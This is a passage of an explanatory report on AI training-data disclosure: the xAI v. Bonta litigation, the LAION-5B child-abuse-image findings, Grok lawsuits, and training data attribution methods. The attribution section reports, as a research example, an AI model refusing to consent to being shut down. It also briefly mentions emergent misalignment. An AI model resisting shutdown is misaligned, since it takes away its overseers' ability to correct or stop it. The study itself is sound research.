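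The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief that the institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed on California's side. The institute argues for a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about commercial products reach the public, and it sees no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech. It supports compelled disclosure here because it is also concerned with listeners, who know little about systems that shape what they read.

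The argument about bias carries some risk for the state. In the lower court, xAI said that the law's real aim was to expose datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", which would make it an attempt to influence what models say. Bernal disagreed because the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill and appears nowhere in the statute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, argues that bias is mainly a technical fault. For example, a diagnostic model trained only on older patients may miss symptoms in younger ones. This argument is reasonable for medical images but weaker for a chatbot that answers political questions, because people disagree about what an unbiased answer would be.

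The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The disclosure duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional claims could continue whichever side wins.

### How much detail a state can demand

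Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act. A narrow ruling for California could also leave little room for stronger laws, because the state defends AB 2013 partly by saying that it requires only high-level descriptions. Sokhansanj observes that xAI's trade secret claim becomes much weaker if the attorney general accepts statements as general as OpenAI's. But accepting them would also make it harder for the state to insist on more detail later.

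In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate certain controversial kinds of content. The court distinguished a company's existing policies from its opinions about them and its reasons for them, which suggests that opinions and reasons would be the hardest details to require from AI developers. xAI relies on this case and singles out two of the twelve topics: how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that nobody disputes why developers clean data.

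The answer is convincing for removing duplicates and broken pages, but less so for deciding whether to keep posts about vaccines or immigration. It is therefore probably safer for a state to require a count of documents than a public explanation of why the developer chose them, although fault often depends on those reasons.

In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit paused part of California's climate disclosure rules. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the state can require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now it cannot require them to report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. The court could divide the training data law's twelve topics in a similar way.

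A state could also collect sensitive details without publishing them, as the EU does with technical documentation. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their public documents, and the state leaves such secrets out of its own reports. Under AB 2013, by contrast, everything a developer discloses is public.

### Food labels and enforcement

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to ingredient labels. xAI's lawyers had made a similar comparison at the February hearing, when they argued that the company's training data are trade secrets. Shen and colleagues say that food labels inspired much of the movement for data transparency, but they think the history of those labels in the United States is a warning.

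The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. Several laws and two main agencies govern food labels, and the agencies use different definitions and procedures. In 1994 the FDA sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two agencies later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no right to sue under the federal labeling laws. Competitors can sue over misleading claims, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did over Coca-Cola's claims about pomegranate juice.

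Training data are harder to check than food because a laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a bottle of juice, but a finished model contains no list of its training documents. Outsiders who suspect that a developer left out a particular dataset can sometimes test for it, but they have no good way to test whether the developer named everything. Even a court can struggle to establish what a model was trained on. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that in September 2026, Meta told authors suing it for copyright infringement that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me".

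Shen and colleagues also argue that AB 2013 gives developers a reason to disclose little. A developer that names a source of pirated books or admits to using personal data gives evidence to people who could sue under copyright or privacy law, where it might lose far more than $2,500. A vague summary is much safer, so developers often have the most reason to leave out the facts that would show fault.

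Developers can also protect themselves by over-reporting. When US law required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be punished for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material offers similar protection. The statement is almost certainly true, but a novelist can't use it to find out whether a particular novel was included.

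These incentives do not fully determine what a company discloses, since Anthropic faced the same legal risks as OpenAI and posted more. Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law, and Bernal found that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement. Still, the department would need staff who understand training data and some access to that data. Without these, it could punish a company for posting nothing but could rarely show that a summary was false.

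### AB 412 and lists of works

Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a second bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), in February 2025. It would require developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data, which would be easier to check than a general description. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers cannot make such a list because there is no complete, searchable record of copyrighted works to compare a dataset with. The bill stalled in the state Senate in July 2025 and was held over to 2026.

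The objection is strong against a complete list. Copyright begins when someone creates a work, even if they never register it, so the thousand joke posts are probably copyrighted too. Their authors may be anonymous, and a developer that crawled billions of pages cannot find out who owns each one.

The argument is weaker against membership access, in which the owner supplies the work and the developer searches for it. The developer then needs only a searchable copy of its own data, not a register of copyrights. Shen and colleagues consider this more useful to creators than a general statement that the data include copyrighted material. Membership access could also help the injured user if the law opened it to people other than copyright owners. A match with one joke post would give the user a reason to ask how many similar posts there were and what the developer had done about them.

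## LAION-5B, a public dataset found to contain child abuse images

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of it. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION-5B's makers had put the whole dataset online, so anyone could search it without a developer's permission. The case therefore tests something close to full access, a level of disclosure that no current law requires.

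### What LAION released

LAION is a non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021 to create open datasets and models. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the dataset. From Common Crawl's archive of web pages, they extracted links to images and the short descriptions that websites provide for people who cannot see them. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, to discard poor matches. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion image-text pairs.

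LAION also used CLIP to filter out illegal images, but it kept pornographic images and tagged them so that users could decide whether to include them. It recommended the dataset only for academic research and presented its release as the first chance for outsiders to audit a collection of this size. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, developers largely ignored the warning against commercial use, and both Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were trained partly on LAION-5B.

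Even this dataset was incomplete, because it contains links to images and not the images themselves. Each developer had to download the images, and websites delete images over time. About 30% of the links that the Stanford researchers checked were already dead. They could see which images a developer might have downloaded in 2022, but they could no longer examine all of them.

### The Stanford investigation

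David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, began the work in September 2023 after another researcher noticed suspicious captions. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied largely on hashes, digital fingerprints that identify a picture without anyone looking at it. His team compared entries in the dataset with child protection organizations' lists of hashes for known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view this material, checked matches. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images.

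The researchers examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008, or about one for every 5.8 million entries in the full dataset. Thiel considered the count far too low because the hash lists are incomplete and many links were dead. He guessed that the real number could be two to five times as high in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

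LAION (2024) later reported that 2,236 links matched lists of more than 16 million hashes, including all 1,008 confirmed by Stanford. LAION calls this an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says it refutes claims of many thousands. But the count would miss any images that the organizations behind the lists didn't already know about. It would also miss altered copies of known images, because LAION used exact hashes, which no longer match once a picture is changed.

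### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said that the GDPR requires the immediate deletion of such data. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had known for weeks. The complaint seems fair, since LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner if Stanford had warned it.

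LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries on 30 August 2024. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new one and use the differences to find the illegal links, so LAION removed tens of millions of other entries along with those links.

The models were harder to withdraw. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safety measures. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. By Thiel's estimate, other people had already built thousands of models from it.

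In 2023, 404 Media reported that there was no precedent for who is responsible when a scraping tool collects illegal images, and that the legal status of a link alone was unclear. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports that in July 2026, plaintiffs in a class action against xAI added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege that it released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the model had been trained on abuse images. Stability AI can still contest the allegation, and the plaintiffs did not sue LAION.

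### Whether the images caused harmful outputs

The investigation established that the images were in LAION-5B, but not which of them a particular model had learned from. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset. Thiel said that the first models learned from a broad part of the dataset, including the pornographic material, where he had found most of the abuse images. LAION found that 1,714 links matched hashes supplied by Thiel, and 788 of these were in the English-language part, one of the subsets used for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion therefore probably learned from some of the images, but the dataset alone is not enough to confirm this.

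Even if it did, the model might have produced the same outputs without the abuse images, by combining lawful images of children with adult sexual content, as Grok might have. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) therefore consider it insufficient to remove only the abuse images. Thiel concedes in his report that finding the images does not prove that they drastically influenced what the model could produce. But he thought they probably had some influence, particularly because the dataset contained multiple copies of the same images, which could make outputs resemble specific victims.

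Nobody can lawfully test the abuse images' effect by training one model with them and another without them, because this would involve possessing abuse images and trying to generate more. Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for ethical and legal reasons. Stable Diffusion's history offers only a rough comparison. Stability AI left out images with high pornography scores when it trained version 2, but this would have removed lawful pornography along with most of the abuse images, so any difference between the versions could come from removing either. Later research found that version 2 could still generate sexually explicit content.

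Thiel attributed the first models' ability to produce child abuse material to the combination of abuse images, pictures of children and adult sexual content in their training data, rather than to the abuse images alone. If he is right, the developers' decision to combine them may be a but-for cause even if no single image is.

### What each actor knew

The evidence about fault is stronger, and much of it came from outside the dataset. Some of the images were on large platforms such as Reddit and Twitter. Thiel assumed that many were posted before the platforms began checking uploads for known abuse images, or before child protection organizations had added those images to their lists. The platforms could have checked their older posts.

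LAION knew about the risk before it released LAION-5B. In 2021, its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Thiel argues that with a child protection organization's help, LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while it was collecting the links. LAION had used its own filters, which it described as rigorous, but now recommends hash lists because filters alone are not reliable enough. LAION, a small non-profit, obtained and used these lists for its 2024 release, though it may not have been able to do so as easily in 2021.

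Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, also helped pay for the computing, as Beaumont (2022) acknowledged in *LAION-5B*. The AI researcher Alex Champandard told 404 Media that someone had reported a suspicious caption there in August 2022. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images and had found none. Ordinary staff could not open suspicious links to check them, because viewing such images is a crime in the United States, even for most researchers.

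Stability AI also helped pay for the dataset, then used it for the kind of product that LAION had advised against. The company had LAION's pornography tags and could have filtered more strictly from the start, as it later did for version 2. The plaintiffs allege that it then loosened the filter because users disliked the restrictions. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), Stability AI said that it takes its ethical responsibilities seriously and has "implemented robust safeguards".

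This record shows precautions that several actors failed to take, which is what Thompson recommends looking for when many people contribute to a harm. But it doesn't show how to weigh a website's slow reply against a developer's choice of data. The record also depended on LAION happening to hold its discussions in the open, which made Vencu's message public. A similar message inside a company might become public only through a lawsuit or a leak.

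### Whether disclosure penalizes open datasets

Thiel could do this research only because the dataset was public. He suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could not check the data behind closed models. His team scanned no public datasets other than LAION's for the report, according to Fortune (2023).

This is the basis for the argument that such investigations punish openness. A company that privately crawled the same websites might have collected the same images without having to withdraw anything or answer questions from the press, so a cautious developer would learn to reveal less. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) points out that Stability AI named LAION's datasets as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it mentioned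 only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. The paper suggests that the scrutiny of LAION may explain the change, though it has no direct evidence of Stability AI's reasons.

This secrecy also makes an open dataset less useful. Investigators could link LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had named the dataset, but *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) notes that poor disclosure by developers made it difficult to find out which other models had used it. The EU's public summaries could provide this information if developers named their large public datasets, as the template requires.

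Thiel proposed addressing the asymmetry by opening closed datasets to public audits too. For known abuse images, even a confidential audit would work, because an inspector can compare hashes without publishing the data or looking at the pictures. Critics also objected that LAION gave everyone who downloaded its list working links to illegal images, which the developer of a closed dataset does not do. This criticism, about distributing harmful material, would have been justified even if every other developer had been equally open.

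The history of LAION-5B only partly supports LAION's claim that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been using online forums to point out some of the abuse images since April 2023. But almost 21 months passed after the dataset's release before someone with the technical means and the right partners published a systematic count.

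### Grok's images and xAI's product decisions

The first lawsuits over sexualized images that users made with Grok around the start of 2026 hardly depended on its training data. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* cites an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok had created more than 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including at least 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors and implied that users were mainly responsible for what they asked Grok to make.

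Indonesia, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and other countries opened investigations. Michigan Public does not report whether they examined Grok's training data, but the class action filed in March is clearly about the product. Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the law firms representing the plaintiffs, accuses xAI of designing and marketing an image generator that could sexualize real people, and of refusing to adopt standard safeguards. The amended complaint includes claims of defective design and negligence. It also alleges that one man used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a single photograph of a child, and that xAI reported him only once and withheld information the police had requested.

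These claims fit how the users made the images. They uploaded photographs of their victims, so Grok did not need to have learned their faces in training. In NPR's tests, which Michigan Public published, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused a request to put a woman in a bikini, although both companies had offered tools in 2025 that allowed it.

A separate lawsuit, filed in August 2026, does concern the training data. The lead plaintiff, a woman whose childhood abuse images have circulated online since at least the early 2000s, alleges that xAI trained Grok on such images. According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs infer that Grok probably learned from abuse images posted on X, Musk's social network, because Grok's terms of service treat posts there as training material. The AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's public summary does not mention removing such material, so the summary does not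 help settle the question. People suing over Stable Diffusion can cite Stanford's count of abuse images in a named dataset, but those suing xAI will probably need a court to order the company to open its records before they can show that even one such image was in its data.

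## Tracing outputs to documents when the training data are open

Even if a court ordered a developer to hand over its training documents and they included a harmful text, the developer could argue that the model would have behaved the same way without it. Training data attribution methods address this argument by estimating how much each training item contributed to a particular output or behavior. These methods are easiest to study on fully open models such as OLMo, whose developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data along with the model.

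### Retraining without an item

The ideal test is the but-for test carried out as an experiment. An investigator retrains the model without one item, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two models' outputs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gold standard but explains that nobody can apply it to a large model, because every item needs its own training run. If the documents in a web crawl of 15 trillion tokens average 1,000 tokens each, testing all of them would take 15 billion runs. Even then, the investigator would miss diffuse causes, because items that matter only in combination have to be removed together, and there are far more possible groups than items.

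Chance makes the comparison harder because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that most attribution methods therefore predict how removing an item would change such models on average. But an injured person wants to know about the particular model that gave the advice. To find out, the investigator has to repeat the original run with the same starting parameters and data order.

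Berdoz and colleagues retrained a small language model that had been trained on 2 million tokens of literary texts. They took four passages it had written, removed the 20, 50 or 100 training texts that an attribution method ranked highest for each passage, and trained the model again. Removing the texts chosen by their own method left the model worse at predicting the passages than removing those chosen by three other methods. This is good evidence that their method finds texts that matter, but a 15-trillion-token crawl is more than 7 million times as large as the training set they used.

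### The influence function

Since the 1970s, statisticians have had a shortcut for estimating the effect of removing an item. They calculate what would happen if the item counted slightly more or less in training, and extrapolate.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on item z, a number that is high when the model predicts the item badly. Training on N items looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss, J(θ). If item z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum the gradient, or slope, is zero:

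∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

The minimum moves as ε changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the speed of that movement:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. Now let f(θ) measure a behavior, such as the log-probability that a chatbot recommends a dangerous cleaning mixture. By the chain rule, the influence of item z on the behavior is:

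−∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The rightmost factor, the gradient of the item's loss, gives the direction in which the item pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a movement, which is larger where the loss is flatter. The gradient of the behavior then converts the movement into a change in behavior. Each item has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N, and the predicted change is the influence multiplied by that value.

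For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, which is also its output, and learn from the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 8. With a loss of ½(θ − z)² for each number z, training settles on their mean, 2. The gradient of the loss for the 8 is 2 − 8 = −6. The Hessian and the gradient of the output are both 1, so the influence of the 8 is +6. Removing the 8 should change the output by 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5. But the remaining numbers have a mean of 0, so the true change is −2.

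The prediction is too small because the formula assumes the curvature stays the same. Removing one of four items lowers the curvature from 1 to 3/4, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives exactly −2. Both this error and the effect of removing the item shrink as the dataset grows. The following figures keep the single 8 and add more zeros.

| Number of items | Model's output | Predicted change without the 8 | True change |
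|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.0792 | −0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000008 | −0.000008 | −0.000008 |

For a million items, the change is close to zero, though the prediction is almost perfect. One document among billions will usually have a tiny influence, however accurately someone measures it.

The method predicts the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up the effects of removing each one. This can fail when many documents each contribute a little. In the example of the 1,000 joke posts, the chatbot needs 600 of them to recommend the cleaning mixture. Removing any one post changes nothing, so each post scores zero and the total is zero, although removing all the posts would end the advice. Scores are more useful if the investigator measures a probability that rises gradually. If each post adds 0.005 to the log-probability of the advice, a thousand posts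 add 5, which makes the advice about 150 times as likely. The total then reveals an effect that is hard to see in any one post, as long as the effects do add up.

### Many small influences

The Hessian is a serious obstacle in large language models because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 billion trillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and uses much smaller matrices for each. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work of this kind had 300 million.

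Grosse and colleagues chose responses to explain, such as an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, and scored 512-token passages from the training data by their influence on each response. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. But they scanned several million passages, so the top 1% was tens of thousands of texts. A score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a passage multiplied the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. They plotted the scores for eight responses, and no passage reached 1 for any of them. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to an increase of about 10%, were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these responses from many passages together.

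Berdoz and colleagues gave a model one more training step on the passages their method had ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of its original output changed. For factual sentences about Wikipedia subjects, the single top passage changed the probability by 134%, more than the top 20 did together. For passages in a literary style, the change rose from 98% with one passage to 471% with 20. A wrong fact may therefore be easier to trace to a single document than a way of speaking, such as a chatbot's habit of giving reckless advice confidently.

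The influential passages also had a more abstract connection to the response in larger models. For the shutdown response, the top passages in the smallest model shared a few words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects such as Anglican bishops in colonial America. In the largest model, they included a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another about a man trying to survive in a desert. If these scores are right, the two writers contributed to the assistant's refusal, but nobody could reasonably blame them for it. An investigator who looked only for texts about shutting down AI systems would also have missed the desert story.

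The scores warrant caution. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which isn't true of large neural networks. Retraining the model to check the estimates was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues instead compared them with how the finished model changes when it learns more from an item while staying close to its existing parameters and outputs. They searched only a fraction of the training data and may have missed more influential passages. They also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a passage came in the opposite order.

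The models they analyzed had only been pretrained, whereas the assistant that gave the responses was larger and had also been fine-tuned. The results therefore concern how a model learns to produce a response, but they do not explain why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. Other researchers have since applied attribution to reinforcement learning and to emergent misalignment, in which training on faulty examples from a narrow domain leads to broadly harmful behavior.

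### Following the whole training run

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in April 2025, avoids the assumption about a single best set of parameters by calculating an item's influence through the actual steps of training. It works backward from the final output. At each step that used the item, it calculates how the output would have changed if the item had counted slightly more in that update, then adds up the results. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the algorithm that makes this calculation practical and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

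To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained the models, and compared the real effects with MAGIC's predictions. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in the right order and 0 if there is no relation. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

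These impressive results make the ideal test look much more feasible. One calculation scores every training item for a given output, at three to five times the cost of training the model. A developer could afford this for a lawsuit if a chatbot's advice came from a fine-tuning dataset of modest size. Tracing the advice to forum posts in the pretraining data would be extremely expensive for a leading model, because the calculation would have to cover the whole pretraining run.

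MAGIC's predictions also get worse as more data are removed, and are clearly weaker at 20% than at 1%. The tests removed random items, whereas someone investigating harmful behavior would want to remove similar ones, such as all the posts that recommend the mixture. Similar posts can substitute for one another, so removing them all may have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

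The method also works only if small changes in the data have smooth, predictable effects on training, which is not true of many standard training procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom can often find a smoother version of a procedure, but an investigator can't change how a developer trained an existing model. They also suggest starting the analysis from the model after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the influence of everything it learned before then.

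A harmful behavior usually appears in many conversations, and MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by calculating scores for well-chosen combinations of outputs and using these to estimate the scores for each one. This worked better than other ways of reducing computation in the paper's tests. But the language model tested had only 92 million parameters and was trained on simple stories.

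### Finding copies with OLMoTrace

Text matching takes much less computation because it requires no gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match an OLMo model's output word for word. The tool looks for the longest matches and ranks the documents that contain them. If a chatbot repeated a joke post verbatim, a user could use OLMoTrace to find the post and perhaps the forum it came from.

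This is evidence of where wording occurs in the data, but a document that contains the same wording as an answer did not necessarily cause it. The model might have learned the sentence from another page or put it together from common phrases. The tool can also miss documents that affected an answer but share no long phrase with it. In Grosse and colleagues' largest model, the passages ranked most influential for the shutdown response shared few words with it.

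Small changes in wording can also break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test on code with renamed variables and functions. For snippets of seven tokens, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, because snippets that short rarely contain a changed name. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name interrupted the match, and the remaining short pieces appeared in many other documents.

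Matches may also be concentrated in the parts of an answer that matter least for responsibility. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) analyzes moral judgments by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which wrote out its reasoning, an explanation and a decision. Of the tokens that OLMoTrace matched to training text, 86% were in the reasoning, 12% in the explanation and only about 1% in the decision, partly because the decision is shorter. Still, someone harmed by a decision would learn little from knowing the sources of the phrases around it.

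### Tests of reliability

To judge whether a method works, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with three tasks: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples, and tracing facts to the texts that support them.

Finding unsafe examples is the task closest to investigating harmful behavior. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and trained models on the mixture. Each method then ranked the training examples by their influence on other unsafe responses. A score of 1 means all the unsafe examples came first. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, the EK-FAC method scored 0.61. When the researchers added safe examples that looked similar, such as refusals of toxic requests, its score fell to 0.33. WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a text is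 harmful without measuring its influence, scored 0.83 before the safe examples were added and 0.82 after.

The methods mistook many refusals for unsafe examples. In a legal dispute, this error could cast suspicion on an annotator who had written refusals to make the model safer. But attribution did find some examples that mattered. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples ranked highest by a method called LESS and retrained the model, it became safer.

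Attribution did better at tracing facts, though no method was best at every task. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting texts, such as Microsoft to Google, to keep word matching from identifying the relevant texts. In a model with 1 billion parameters, LESS placed 50% of the relevant texts in its top 50, compared with about 31% for a keyword search. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the best attribution method found 62.6%, but simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts found 62.5%.

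The weaknesses of individual methods would be less worrying if several methods agreed about which documents mattered. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families: those based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that represent the meaning of texts, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of five datasets, which produced 35 models. For each one, they compared how the methods scored 1,000 documents.

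They found little agreement between families. One test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method relied on shared words and the other on representations of meaning. Even some methods in the same family produced very different rankings. The overall rankings from influence functions and simpler gradient methods had almost no correlation, although each type's scores predicted fairly well which of two documents the other would rank higher.

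A method that compares words measures resemblance, while an influence function estimates the effect of removing a document, so their rankings needn't be identical. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that every method is wrong. Schoenegger and Roth didn't test which rankings were correct. But someone who sees only one ranking can't tell how much the others differ from it.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests tracing methods on answers whose sources are known. The three Microsoft researchers trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked the models questions that only these articles could answer. They also wrote decoys, which covered the same subject in similar words but left out or changed the crucial fact. A method succeeded if it ranked the right article, or a rewritten version of it, in its top ten.

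Choosing the best existing search method for each model and type of question gave an average success rate of 37.3%. A new method, trained on examples with known sources, raised this to 52.2%. Its success rate was highest on plain questions, at 77.2%, but fell to 17.7% on indirect ones. Users often ask indirect questions, so the lower figure is relevant to real investigations.

The test was in some ways easier than a real investigation. The researchers knew that the answer came from one of a few thousand articles, and they counted any rewritten version as correct. If 1,000 people had posted versions of the same joke, such a method might find the joke without showing which posts influenced the output. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". They describe their system as an aid for people who audit models, not as an "automated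 system for assigning legal or causal responsibility".

### What attribution requires

The methods need different information. OLMoTrace needs every training text in searchable form, but not the model's parameters. Influence functions need the parameters and the texts to be scored. MAGIC needs all of this plus the training code, the order of the data, the original random choices, and the model's state at each step, either from saved copies (checkpoints) or from rerunning the training. Shen and colleagues' levels of data disclosure supply only some of this information.

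| Level of disclosure | What an investigator receives | Attribution it allows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about datasets and the supply chain, including public summaries | Descriptions and some names of sources | None, unless a named dataset is itself public | The texts and the model |
| Membership access | A yes or no for a given item | None, though it can rule an item out | The other texts and the model |
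| Subset access | A sample, or some of the datasets | Text matching within that part | The other texts and the model |
| Full access to the data | Every text from one or more stages of training | Text matching, and estimates from a substitute model | The real model's parameters, training code and checkpoints |

Even the highest level of data disclosure does not let an investigator compute an influence function on the model that caused the harm, because the disclosure does not include the model's parameters. If anyone can download the model but its developer keeps the training data secret, an investigator can calculate gradients but has no list of training texts to score.

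Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how well an outsider can trace a model's outputs to its training data without the model's parameters. They trained substitute models on the same data as a target model, calculated attribution scores on the substitutes, and checked whether these scores predicted how the target would change when trained on different subsets of the data. The substitute's design mattered more than its size. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.32 for a substitute of the same design, 0.28 for a similar one with a quarter of the parameters, and 0.10 for a larger one with a less similar design. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it was 0.17 for the same design and 0.16 for a smaller version. Training the substitutes to imitate the target's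 outputs made little difference.

An outsider who knows a model's general design can therefore do nearly as well as someone who knows it exactly, but a correlation of 0.17 is weak evidence in either case. A score is also not proof that a model learned from a text. When they calculated scores with a version of GPT-2 that had not yet been trained on the dataset in question, the scores predicted the effects of removing data slightly better than scores from the trained version did (correlations of 0.18 and 0.16). A text's score can evidently reflect what the text is like, whether or not the model has seen it.

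Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has all the training data, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act are making data more transparent. The Act's public summaries are far from sufficient, because the outsider needs the texts themselves even when using a substitute model.

### Scores as evidence in court

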